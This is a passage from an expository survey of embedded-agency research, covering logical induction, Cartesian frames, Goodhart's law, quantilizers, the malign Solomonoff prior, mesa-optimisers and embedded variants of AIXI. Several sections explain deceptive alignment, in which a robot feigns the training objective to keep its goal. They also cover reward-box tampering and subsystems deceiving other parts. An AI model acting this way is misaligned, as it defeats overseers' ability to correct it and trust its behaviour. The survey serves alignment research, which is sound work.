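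For an embedded agent, the main advance is that the criterion does not assume realizability, so the reasoner's hypotheses need not include a correct theory of all mathematics. It requires instead that no strategy in a large class can find a lasting fault in the reasoner's prices, and even a reasoner smaller than its subject can meet that standard.

But the algorithm still has to run for far longer than the traders it defends against, just as AIXItl runs for far longer than the programs it chooses between. A trader with as much computing time as the algorithm might exploit it.

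The guarantees are also about the long run, and nobody can say in general how long that is. Provable sentences end up at a price of \$1, and unprovable ones end up below it. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence, a day after which its price stays within a chosen distance of its final value. One could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also checking, for smaller and smaller distances, whether the price after the named day was too far below \$1 to end up there. No program can decide provability for every sentence, so no program can always name such a day.

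Garrabrant and colleagues call their work a partial solution and the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and does not select which questions to reason about or which actions to take. Demski and Garrabrant later described the work as an early attempt to do for mathematical uncertainty what Solomonoff induction does for uncertainty about the world. It gives Emmy a standard for some of her beliefs but leaves open what would have happened if she had acted differently.

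### Several models of one world

An agent smaller than its world has to rely on simplified models, and it usually needs several. A delivery robot might plan its route on a map of rooms and corridors but use a detailed model of its wheels to climb a ramp. The map may show the ramp as passable when the wheel model predicts that the robot will slip. Disagreement between two rough models may be harmless, or one of them may need revising. Demski and Garrabrant note that standard probability theory gives a poor account of how to move between such models or when to switch to the more accurate one.

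Goals depend on these levels too. Soares's diamond-making agent lost track of its goal when a better theory of physics had no atoms in it. People seem to avoid this, and Demski and Garrabrant suggest it is because human values concern things in high-level models, such as friends and houses. A discovery about quarks leaves those models mostly intact. Demski and Garrabrant have no answer for what should happen to values if the high-level model changes completely. The problem also extends to agents that are not embedded, since an agent outside the world could find a better theory that no longer includes what it wants.

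MIRI had earlier proposed bridge hypotheses as the way an agent should connect its data to a physical world. An agent that uses them first describes the universe as if from outside and then looks for its own place in it. Demski and Garrabrant also doubt that this is the right structure, and remark that it is not how they imagine babies learn.

### Frames in place of a boundary

Garrabrant's next theory, Cartesian frames, allows many boundaries between agent and environment. In the slides for an October 2020 talk, *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) lists Hutter's model of an agent, game theory and Judea Pearl's work on causality among the theory's "conceptual parents". *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* criticises traditional models for assuming a single way of dividing up the world and a stable relation between the agent's inputs and outputs.

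A Cartesian frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds is a triple

$$C=(A,E,\cdot), \qquad \cdot : A\times E\to W$$

where $A$ is the set of options open to the agent, $E$ is the set of possible states of the environment, and $a\cdot e$ is the world that results from option $a$ in state $e$. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, give the example of a driver choosing a route. The numbers are how much she likes each outcome.

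| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaside road** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **Highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If she discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather, she gains a row. The theory describes how the old frame fits inside the new one. It treats an agent that has committed to fewer options as a subagent of its earlier self. A sales department is also a subagent of its company, and the two have different environments. One can also make a frame coarser, for example by ignoring the colour of somebody's socks, which gives a precise way to relate models at different levels.

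Observation no longer needs a fixed channel. An agent can observe something, in the theory's sense, if it can make its choice depend on that thing. Suppose it may rain, and an agent can carry an umbrella or leave it at home. If those are its only two options, it cannot observe the weather. It can if it also has the options "carry the umbrella only if it rains" and "carry it only if it doesn't".

A frame can include a world where a meteor destroys the Earth before the agent is born. All of the agent's options lead to the same result in that world, so the agent has no influence there. The frame can therefore represent the agent's absence without an invented percept, whereas AIXI's defenders had to invent one to represent death. But the frame gives no rule for learning how likely such a world is.

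Cartesian frames let the modeler choose where to draw the boundary between agent and environment, but every frame still has one. The theory also assumes that the agent can freely choose among its options. The five-and-ten problem arises because an agent that knows its own code cannot make that assumption. Cartesian frames are therefore more useful for describing agents at different sizes and levels than for explaining how an agent should decide.

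Garrabrant and colleagues wrote their 2021 paper for philosophers and hoped the theory would help in studying how a group's rationality relates to its members'. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) uses Cartesian frames as its basic model of an agent because they separate the agent from its environment while still treating it as embedded.

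In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would shift its focus to policy and public communication, because it thought research on aligning AI was very unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares put the case for stopping the development of more capable AI to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Hutter and his collaborators have produced several of the newest formal models of embedded agents.

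## Robust delegation and subsystem alignment

The other two subproblems in the 2018 survey, robust delegation and subsystem alignment, concern what happens to an agent's goals when a successor or one of its parts does some of its work. Both grew out of older objections to AIXI but also apply to many systems that have little in common with it.

### Trusting a smarter successor

The Gödel machine and the tiling agents of 2013 could state their goal exactly, and had to decide whether a new version of their code would serve it. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that can't write down its goal in full and whose successor is far more intelligent. They compare the problem to royal succession and to setting up an organisation that will keep to its purpose. The agent has all the power at first because it decides what the successor is like, but the successor's greater intelligence gives it the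 power afterwards.

The successor also faces difficulties, similar to those of a machine trying to help a toddler. The toddler may be too irrational to have definite goals, or the machine's choice of questions may make the toddler seem to want almost anything. The machine must be more capable than the toddler to be useful, but then the toddler can't supervise it well.

Vingean reflection, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, means trusting a future self or successor to pursue one's goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do. People do this when they plan a driving route through a new city but leave the individual steps for later. Standard decision theory cannot describe this trust because it assumes logical omniscience, so an agent that knows its later self will act optimally also knows which action it will take.

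Models of Vingean reflection have to avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, in which each version of an agent leaves a task to the next. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the existing models work only for limited kinds of agent, such as one that accepts any outcome above a fixed threshold.

UDT has a related problem. It prevents conflict between earlier and later selves by having the earlier self choose a response to every possible observation. With two actions and ten possible observations, there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ such policies, and with twenty observations there are over a million. The less capable earlier self therefore has the larger space to search. Garrabrant (2017), in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, concluded that a single centre of control has to govern the agent at all times. It must be simple enough for the early agent to follow,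 and the powerful later agent must keep working on its behalf.

### Selecting on a flawed measure

An agent that builds a successor from scratch has to give it a goal, but usually has only a rough measure of what it wants. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen, following a paper by Garrabrant and David Manheim.

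The mildest, *regressional* Goodhart, needs only an imperfect measure. Suppose an agent tests 100 designs for a successor. Their true values $V$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each test score $S$ is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. Half of the variation in the scores is then error, so

$$E[V\mid S]=\frac{S}{2}$$

The highest of the 100 scores is about 3.5 on average, but the design that earned it has an expected value of only about 1.8. An agent that treats the score as the design's true value will overestimate that value by about 1.8 on average. Halving every score first corrects the estimate, but the agent will still choose the same design.

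Sometimes a correction also improves the choice. Suppose instead that each error is either +10 or −10, with equal probability. The highest score, about 12.2, belongs to the best of the roughly 50 designs with a positive error, and its true value is about 2.2. But a score near 10 almost certainly contains an error of +10, and one near −10 an error of −10. An agent that knows this can subtract the errors and choose the best of all 100 designs, worth about 2.5. But it has to know how the errors arise, so the remedy depends on realizability, and the calculation may also require too much computation.

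In *extremal* Goodhart, strong selection leads to options so unusual that the measure no longer tracks the goal at all. Weak selection may give no warning of this. One proposed safeguard is a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor described in 2015. The designers supply a trusted distribution $P$ over actions, under which the average overestimate of an action's value is at most $c$. The quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction $f$ of this distribution. Even if all the overestimation is concentrated in that fraction,

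$$\text{expected overestimate}\le \frac{c}{f}$$

Suppose $P$ gives equal probability to 1,000 plans, and one of them is a disaster that the measure overrates by 100 points. The average overestimate is only 0.1 points, but an agent that always takes the highest-rated plan is certain to choose the disaster if it is rated highest. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1 per cent has at most a one in ten chance of choosing it, and one that picks from the top 10 per cent has at most a one in a hundred chance.

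But someone has to find a distribution that deserves this trust and estimate its average error. Lowering $f$ also seems to improve performance until it suddenly leads to failure. A quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that are also quantilizers, so self-improvement may remove the safeguard.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an agent tries to achieve a goal by changing something that correlates with it but does not cause it, like carrying an umbrella to make it rain. To avoid this mistake, the agent needs an account of counterfactuals that decision theory does not yet provide. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent deliberately manipulates the measure. This can happen even when an agent is choosing its own successor, because a search through a rich enough set of programs will come across some that manipulate the measure used to select them.

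### Pointing to a value

Dai complained in 2002 that AIXI would obtain its reward without doing the work, and the delusion box formally modeled how an agent could do so. In robust delegation, this complaint becomes the question of how a capable successor can learn what its maker wants without gaining from tampering with the source of that information.

The programmers could try to stop AIXI from seizing its reward button by replacing the button with a box inside AIXI that judges events and punishes any attempt to interfere with it. AIXI would still gain by taking control of the box.

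In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed a different use of the box. His *observation-utility maximiser* uses the current box to rate the predicted outcome of each plan. Suppose a cleaning robot considers rewiring the box to report full marks for a dirty floor. A reward-seeking robot favours the plan because it predicts full marks, but Dewey's robot uses the current box to rate the outcome, a dirty floor and a broken box, and gets a low score. The realistic agent of 2016 protected its current utility function for the same reason.

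This removes the incentive to rewire the box, but somebody still has to get the utility function right. Dewey's agent can learn it gradually, starting from a range of possible functions that humans specify. To learn what humans want, it must first identify the humans. Even then, it might give them a drug that makes them want only the drug, because that wish would be easier to satisfy. Demski and Garrabrant write, "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." They want a *stable pointer*, a way of referring to values that gives the agent no reason to interfere with whatever holds them.

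The source of the feedback also matters. If a faulty sensor in one room always reports full reward, and the robot gets information about that room only from that sensor, it may stay there forever. Everitt and four colleagues showed in 2017 that an agent can learn the correct values despite some corrupt feedback if it also receives feedback about the room from other places. But the original agent, which is supposed to provide the feedback, may know too little to judge what a smarter successor does. Christiano and two colleagues proposed extending the overseer's abilities by having many simulated copies of it divide a problem between them. Those copies might start a large search for solutions without knowing what it will find.

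### Parts that work against the whole

Suppose one part of an agent forms beliefs about the world, and another chooses actions and judges its success by those beliefs. If the second part becomes much more capable, it can make itself appear more successful by deceiving the first. Demski and Garrabrant admit that treating both parts as agents isn't very realistic, but they use the example to introduce *robustness to relative scale*, which means that a design does not depend on its parts being about equally powerful. Some image generators train one network to make pictures and another to detect fakes, and training can fail if either becomes too strong, because the weaker one no longer gets a useful signal. An agent should also not rely on outwitting its own parts.

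Dividing up a task can also create conflict. A house-building agent might delegate the stairs to a part that cares about nothing else, and that part could sacrifice the rest of the house for better stairs. A part that understood the whole project would avoid this, but it would effectively be a second house-builder inside the first. In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned the assumption that such parts would have long-term goals. A part that can only draw, and has an hour to draw a staircase, has little reason to try to control the rest of the house.

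Demski and Garrabrant think subsystems that somebody has designed may not be very hard to align. They worry more about subsystems found by search. When nobody knows how to solve a problem directly, an agent or a programmer may try many programs and keep whichever does best, and that program may pursue a goal of its own.

AIXItl searches over candidate agents and gives control to the one that reports the highest expected reward. Hutter required a proof that each candidate never overestimates its reward. Without this requirement, a program that simply reported the maximum reward would take control. Solomonoff induction has no similar filter, because its programs only make predictions.

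### Schemers inside Solomonoff induction

In 2016 Christiano argued that some of these predictors might be dangerous too. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out Christiano's argument in steps. A program's weight in Solomonoff's prior falls with its length but not with its running time, so a short program can have a high weight even if it simulates a whole universe for billions of years. Xu estimated that the rules of the Game of Life, a starting pattern and a rule for reading out one cell might fit into about 16 bytes.

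Intelligent beings might evolve in such a universe and discover how simple its laws are. They could then infer that its history affects the predictions of anyone who uses Solomonoff induction, and take control of the cells most likely to serve as output. If they predicted a user's data correctly for long enough, they could give a false prediction just before an important decision and steer that decision in their favour.

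Xu argues that a program needs no extra bits to predict honestly and then switch, because the beings decide when to switch. In this it differs from the halting programs in the argument about the anvil, which need extra bits to specify when they halt.

After simulating the real universe, the honest program needs extra bits to specify which camera on which planet produces the data. The beings can ignore most places because they care only about those where someone will use their particular version of Solomonoff induction to make an important decision. Xu guessed that this leaves between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and about one in a thousand decisions. Together, these guesses raise the beings' relative weight by a factor of $10^9$ to $10^{12}$, or 30 to 40 bits. If their universe took 50 bits more to describe than the real one and everything else were equal, the honest program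 would still have more weight.

Solomonoff's error bound offers little protection against dishonest programs. Suppose they have 1,000 times the weight of the honest program when they make their false prediction. The mixture then gives the truth a probability of about 1/1,000 and loses about 10 bits. If the honest program is a million bits long, the bound allows a total loss of a million bits and does not restrict when the errors occur.

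In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist doubted that beings inside a computable universe could understand an incomputable mixture well enough to control it. A commenter on LessWrong replied that the beings need only predict more efficiently than the search that contains them, and that different algorithms for the same task often differ greatly in efficiency. This seems a fair answer for practical searches, but it doesn't show that any such beings would find the effort worthwhile, and all of the numbers in the argument are guesses.

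### Optimisers produced by training

Hubinger, van Merwijk and three colleagues, including Garrabrant, restated the concern for neural networks in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Yudkowsky had earlier called learned optimizers "optimization daemons", a term they rejected as too suggestive of human beings.

An optimiser, in the paper's sense, searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search. Training is a *base optimiser*, since it searches for good network parameters. If the trained network is itself an optimiser, it is called a *mesa-optimiser* (the paper glosses *mesa* as Greek for "below"). The term refers to the whole trained network, so a mesa-optimiser need not be a subsystem.

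Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show why training might favour such a network. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the range of possible policies, and the network will face $N$ situations that need completely different policies. If building a network that can do $x$ bits of its own search costs $f(x)$ bits, the total available in each situation is

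$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Let $P$ be 1,000 and $f(x)$ be $10x$. With 5 situations, a network that does no search gets 200 bits for each, while one that relies entirely on search gets 100. With 100 situations, the first gets only 10 bits for each and the second still gets 100. Varied tasks therefore favour search, at least in this model, which assumes that the number of bits needed to learn to search does not depend on how varied the tasks are.

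The network's objective may differ from the one used in training. If every door in a set of training mazes is red, a network may learn to look for red things. It scores perfectly in training, but in a maze with blue doors it may walk skilfully to some other red object. The paper compares this mismatch to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, although some choose not to have children.

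*Deceptive alignment*, in which a system pretends to share the training objective, is more dangerous. In the paper's example, training rewards a robot for going to corner A, but the robot wants to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and training can change it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the other three. A robot that knows this will go to A until training can no longer change it. To deceive in this way, a system needs a goal that extends beyond the next change to its parameters, some knowledge of what training rewards, and an expectation that the threat of change will end.

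Testing may not expose a network that behaves well at first and misbehaves later. Demski and Garrabrant consider a program that should print only 1s, where a single 0 is a catastrophe. Among all programs of length $L$ that eventually print a 0, the longest initial run of 1s grows faster with $L$ than any computable function. Therefore, no computable schedule of tests can guarantee that every program is safe. This argument assumes that nobody can understand the program's code, which would make the problem easy.

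The 2019 argument was theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the machine learning systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and that they did not know whether later systems would. They also had no general, precise definition of an optimiser that they could use to check whether a system was one.

### Do these problems depend on the boundary?

Much of Goodhart's law does not depend on the Cartesian boundary. A club that picks basketball players by height will overestimate their ability even if nothing on the court can affect the people choosing. The network that looks for red doors may run on a computer outside the maze, as the program that learned Pacman did. Any system produced by a search can acquire the wrong objective.

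Deceptive alignment is different, because the robot in the grid behaves well only to stop training from changing its goal. AIXI assumes that nothing can change how it chooses its actions, so it would have no such motive. Vingean reflection also depends partly on the boundary, because an agent that has unlimited computing power and never changes has no smarter successor to trust, though humans who build an AI system do.

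MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018) argues that delegation is a basic problem for embedded agents. It acknowledges that building a successor may look less fundamental than making decisions or modelling the world, but calls the distinction between a successor and a future self "a dualistic view". To an embedded agent, both are parts of the environment. This justifies studying them together, but it makes the category broad enough to include other parts of the environment, such as a new employee.

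Christiano's argument that simulators could manipulate the predictions of Solomonoff induction is a more specific test. Wyeth, a universal-AI researcher, had reasoned that if a good predictor gives weight to the simulators, people should too, so there is no attack to worry about. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, partly concedes the point to Christiano. Solomonoff induction does not start with the information that it runs on a computer, so before any data arrives it must give some weight to the data coming from inside a star or a cloud of dust. An honest program needs extra bits to specify a robot on an inhabited planet. The simulators are interested only in decision makers, so their program can leave out most of those bits. Wyeth still guesses that the Solomonoff mixture is not dangerous in practice, partly because the simulators' universe would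 have to be simple, produce life fairly quickly and contain a great deal of computing power.

A predictor that modeled itself as a physical machine would remove this advantage, but perhaps not the threat. According to *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, aliens could build many physical predictors and feed them the same data as the one humans use. A predictor estimating which of these machines it was would then assign a high probability to being one of theirs. The post also notes that a convolutional neural network large enough to simulate the Game of Life would have the original problem. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, extends the danger to any reasoner that concludes it is probably in a simulation.

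Demski and Garrabrant trace the difficulty of subsystem alignment to searching a large space for something that can solve a problem nobody yet understands. This explanation does not rely on the boundary either.

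## The universal-AI researchers' defence and their embedded versions of AIXI

Hutter presents AIXI as a definition of the goal of artificial intelligence, and his collaborators defend it as a standard for measuring real agents. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues call AIXI the "gold-standard" for making decisions in unknown environments. On this view, AIXI can be a useful standard even though no physical machine could meet it. Soares had already objected that a standard that treats agents as separate from their environment does not directly apply to physical agents.

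The universal-AI researchers also have a mathematical reason for placing the agent outside its world. Because AIXI's hypotheses take the actions as input, its mixture $\xi$ satisfies, for every computable environment $\mu$,

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

Here $e_{1:t}$ are the percepts up to cycle $t$, and the double bar separates them from the actions $a_{1:t}$, which the hypothesis takes as given. Solomonoff's guarantee follows from this inequality, which holds for any actions, including AIXI's own, even though no program can compute them. An agent that also has to predict its own actions loses this guarantee unless its hypotheses include itself.

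Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, adds that the critics' standard is very hard to meet. A theory of embedded agency that covers limited computing power would have to specify something like the best program for a given physical machine. Even an approximate answer would more or less solve the problem of building artificial intelligence. Wyeth, who calls himself an AIXI enthusiast, concedes that the theory of AIXI cannot directly help with limited computing power, since an agent with unlimited computation never needs a calculator or a scratchpad.

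### A standard that depends on the machine

Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as a "nearly parameter-free" standard. The main remaining parameter is the universal machine $U$, which determines how long each program is. For a predictor, the choice of machine adds at most a constant to the total loss. But Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) showed that this choice can completely change what AIXI does.

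Suppose a universal machine reads five bits and then runs the rest of the program on an ordinary machine. If the five bits are all zeros, it leaves the program's output unchanged. Otherwise, once the agent does anything but stay idle, it replaces every later reward with 0. Each ordinary program is only 5 bits longer on this machine, so a predictor's total loss would rise by at most 5 bits.

For AIXI, however, 31 of the 32 possible openings lead to a world that punishes any activity. As long as the agent stays idle, all 32 predict the same percepts, so its experience never changes the 31-to-1 odds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, becoming active is worth at most 1/32, or about 0.03 per cycle. An AIXI that always expects 0.04 per cycle from staying idle will therefore never become active.

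Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable machine can make AIXI follow any computable policy that earns it at least a little reward. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence uses the same program lengths, so on the machine in the example it would rank the idle agent first. Leike and Hutter also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because some environment rewards that policy and punishes all others. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random.

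A machine that punishes activity is an odd choice, but there is no agreed definition of a natural one. More exploration, such as the Thompson sampling that Leike and colleagues used, would help an agent recover from a bad choice of machine, but it is dangerous. Catt and colleagues cite a proof that agents meeting certain stronger standards, which require learning to act optimally, are certain to die. Catt and colleagues still consider maximising expected reward under one's own beliefs the best criterion available. AIXI can serve as a standard under that criterion, but only relative to a chosen machine.

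### Self-AIXI

AIXI repeats its whole search of possible futures in every cycle, and Catt and colleagues wanted to replace this planning with learning. The game-playing program MuZero avoids some of this work by training a network to predict the moves its own search would choose. Catt and colleagues' agent, Self-AIXI, replaces almost all of the planning with predictions of its own actions.

Self-AIXI has two mixtures. The mixture $\xi$ covers possible environments, and each percept changes its weights. The mixture $\zeta$ covers the policies that the agent might be following, and each of the agent's own actions changes its weights. After a history $h$, the agent takes the action

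$$a_t=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected future reward if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one has only a single maximum. The chosen action is at least as good, by the agent's own estimate, as what $\zeta$ expected on average. The action then enters the history, $\zeta$ learns to expect such improvements, and the next choice starts from a better forecast.

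Wyeth gives an example of how this can go wrong. An agent on an island would rather be on the next one. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0, and the agent gives probability $p$ to swimming once it has jumped in. AIXI would jump, since its formula assumes it will make the best choice in the water. Self-AIXI values jumping at $p$. If $p$ is 0.6, it jumps, finds that swimming is worth more than sinking, and swims. If $p$ is 0.4, it stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum.

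Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's over time under two conditions. The first is that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among the policies in $\zeta$, which is realizability applied to the agent itself. They left finding a non-trivial class with this property to future work, and Wyeth and colleagues later found one using reflective oracles. The second condition limits how much worse the agent would perform after actions it doesn't take than after those it does. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this condition holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that it essentially assumes the conclusion, because it requires the agent to know that it would perform well after an action it has never taken.

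In a small experiment in the same paper, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others. This modestly supports replacing planning with learning, but it doesn't test either condition of the theorem.

Catt and colleagues do not claim that Self-AIXI is embedded. They cite Orseau and Ring's space-time embedding as work that goes further, and call its physicalism more realistic than the usual dualism. Self-AIXI models itself but keeps that model separate from its model of the world. Its actions never change its beliefs about the environment, and its percepts never change its beliefs about its own policy.

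### Joint AIXI

A more direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its whole history, including its own actions, with a single Solomonoff mixture. Wyeth recalls being convinced, when he first worked with Hutter, that he had solved the problem this way. Other researchers had generally assumed that such an agent would fail, which led them to study reflective AIXI, but nobody had proved that it would. Wyeth and Hutter defined the agent, which they call joint AIXI, and tried to find out whether it fails.

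Let $\xi_U$ be Solomonoff's mixture over complete histories of actions and percepts, with hypotheses $\nu_i$ and initial weights $w_i$. Joint AIXI plans many steps ahead, as AIXI does, but it predicts the next percept by

$$\xi_U(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\sum_i w_i(h\,a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t\mid h\,a_t), \qquad w_i(h\,a_t)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a_t)}{\xi_U(h\,a_t)}$$

A hypothesis now gains weight if it predicted the agent's actions well, including the action $a_t$ that the agent is only considering. Joint AIXI therefore treats its own actions as evidence about the world, as evidential decision theory recommends. This could help it against a copy of itself, but it also requires joint AIXI to predict its own actions, which may be too complex for any hypothesis in its mixture. In that case, Solomonoff's guarantee does not apply. Hutter's separate action channel avoids this difficulty.

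Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI in a world that echoes its actions, returning 0 for 0 and 1 for 1. AIXI would learn this quickly, because the echo is a very short program. They proved that joint AIXI does not learn it on some infinite sequence of actions. Along this sequence, the probability that its mixture assigns to all the percepts so far tends to zero, even though the actions determine the percepts.

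Their proof adapts a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about predicting a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes the counterexample, in which an adversary uses the predictor's forecasts to choose the free bits so that, infinitely often, the predictor gives the correct repetition a probability well below 1. If that probability is 0.9 each time, the product of the probabilities falls below 1 per cent after 44 such steps.

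### Where the missing probability goes

Normalising the mixture removes the failure in the echo world. Normalising divides the probabilities of the possible next percepts by their sum, so they add up to 1. Suppose joint AIXI gives probability 0.60 to the correct echo and 0.01 to the wrong one, and leaves 0.39 unassigned. After normalisation, the correct echo has a probability of about 0.98.

Wyeth and Hutter proved that the normalised predictor eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions an adversary chooses. The original joint AIXI therefore eventually stops expecting the wrong echo, but it still gives too much probability to there being no next percept. If the missing probability represents death, as in Hutter's 2016 work, this agent keeps overestimating its risk of dying, which is the opposite of the immortalism that Bensinger attributed to AIXI.

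Wyeth and Hutter doubted that the positive result would extend to environments with random percepts, and left this as an open problem. Kusum has since solved the corresponding problem for the reflective version of Solomonoff's predictor. The proof starts with a rule that covers only some bits, such as one that makes every second bit repeat the one before. Kusum then constructs a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the reflective predictor's forecasts everywhere else.

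Programs that consult the oracle can compute these forecasts, so the constructed hypothesis is in the reflective predictor's mixture. The hypothesis and the predictor make different predictions only where the rule applies, so the usual inequality limits the predictor's errors there. If the rule and a fixed overhead take 100 bits to describe, the expected sum of squared errors is below 35, even if no computable process generates the other bits. The rule may give probabilities instead of definite bits.

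The same argument does not work for Solomonoff's original predictor, because no ordinary program can compute its forecasts. The problem remains open for that predictor. Kusum's theorems are about prediction, so they do not determine how an agent that used these predictions would act.

In the echo world an adversary chooses joint AIXI's actions, but in practice the agent would choose them itself. Wyeth and Hutter also do not know whether it would ever choose a sequence that prevents it from learning. Such a sequence would have to be uncomputable, but nobody has shown that joint AIXI's own actions are computable, so it might still choose one. Wyeth and Hutter regard the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI as a justification for Hutter's original decision to treat actions as inputs.

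### A robot that cannot rely on itself

Wyeth does not think Soares's HeatingUp game shows a fault in AIXI. He argues that if an approximation of AIXI can choose which computations run on its hardware, it will learn which ones heat the hardware. If it can't choose, the game is unfair. He considers it more serious when heat or radiation makes the hardware carry out actions that the agent did not choose.

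Suppose AIXI controls a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In one room, cleaning gives a reward of 1 per cycle, but radiation makes the robot do something useless in 40 per cent of cycles, so the average reward is 0.6. In a shielded room, cleaning always works and gives a reward of 0.7, so the robot should work there. But if the history records the actions the robot actually performed, AIXI finds that cleaning the first room has always given a reward of 1, and it keeps returning there, planning to clean in every cycle.

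Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant called hardened AIXI, which in each cycle recalculates the actions it chose in all earlier ones. It finds that it chose to clean every time and that this worked only 60 per cent of the time. It then treats the fault as part of the environment, much as the anonymous specialist did when defending AIXI in 2014.

Wyeth's newer proposal, self-reflective AIXI, doesn't need this repair. It uses a reflective oracle to predict actions and percepts together, and like Self-AIXI it plans only one step ahead. Unlike reflective AIXI, it doesn't assume that it will always control its future actions. It learns that it will often do something useless once it is in the first room, and it takes this into account before going in. Wyeth argues that the agent's estimates converge to the correct values if the fault leaves every action some fixed chance of occurring.

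Without that assumption, the agent may doubt itself without reason, like the swimmer who stays on the shore. An agent that plans its whole future would jump, but it could not consider the radiation. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent acts almost optimally if it is nearly certain that it will keep using the same decision rule. He later added a note that the proof is broken and that he does not think the theorem is true as stated.

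### Universes in place of environments

Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, came to embedded agency from the problem of training several learning agents together. Standard methods use past experience to improve an agent's policy, but that experience quickly becomes outdated if the other agents are learning too. Some newer methods predict how the others will learn, but often assume that the others make no such predictions. One member of the group wrote in a forum discussion that they were also heavily inspired by Demski and Garrabrant.

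Their agents have hypotheses about *universes*. A universe is a probability distribution over complete histories, so it describes the agent's own behaviour as well as everything around it. In each cycle the agent chooses an action, receives a percept, and uses both to update the weight it gives each universe.

This can change the agent's move in the game against a copy. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.4 to a universe where both players cooperate, 0.4 to one where both defect, and 0.1 to each of the two where only one cooperates. Whichever move it considers, it expects the copy to make the same move with probability 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. This is above the 5/7 needed with the payoffs of the 2003 challenge, so the agent cooperates. An agent with the same beliefs about the copy would defect if it didn't treat its own action as evidence.

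Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for short programs produces such links between agents without any special assumption. Two unrelated agents of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe. Two copies of one agent take 1,000 bits, plus perhaps 20 for the instruction to run the program twice. A universe with copies therefore has about $2^{980}$ times as much prior weight. The argument also applies to agents that are only partly alike, such as AI systems trained from the same base model.

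If the agent's hypotheses include the true universe, its predictions about itself and the other agents converge to the truth. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent's policy, which depends on the agent's initial weights, so adjusting the weights also changes the universe they must fit. Meulemans and colleagues meet the condition both by extending the reflective-oracle construction to universes and by proving the existence of a *reflective universal inductor*, a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can use.

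Meulemans and colleagues also define new kinds of equilibrium. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are linked to those of others. They prove that their agents come to play approximately such an equilibrium, which can include mutual cooperation with a copy. Such cooperation is never a Nash equilibrium in a single game. Reaching an *embedded equilibrium*, in which those beliefs reflect the true similarities between the agents, requires further conditions.

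### How far these agents are embedded

Meulemans and colleagues call Self-AIXI "fundamentally a decoupled Bayesian agent" because it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Wyeth thinks this separation makes less difference. He shows that with reflective oracles, a joint mixture and a pair of separate mixtures give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. An agent with separate mixtures can therefore approximately learn that it is embedded, and one with a joint mixture can learn that it is not.

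Both positions seem reasonable, because they apply on different timescales. A constant factor matters little over a long history. It matters most in a single game against a copy, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2003, because the agent has no time to learn and its initial weights decide what it does.

Agents that treat their actions as evidence also have trouble with actions they are almost certain not to take. Meulemans and colleagues avoid dividing by zero by requiring the mixture to give every possible history some probability, which it does if it includes one universe where everything happens at random. But the agent may then judge an unlikely action mainly by what would happen in that random universe, much as in Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic ray example. Wyeth also considers it an open question what his agent would do after reading its own source code.

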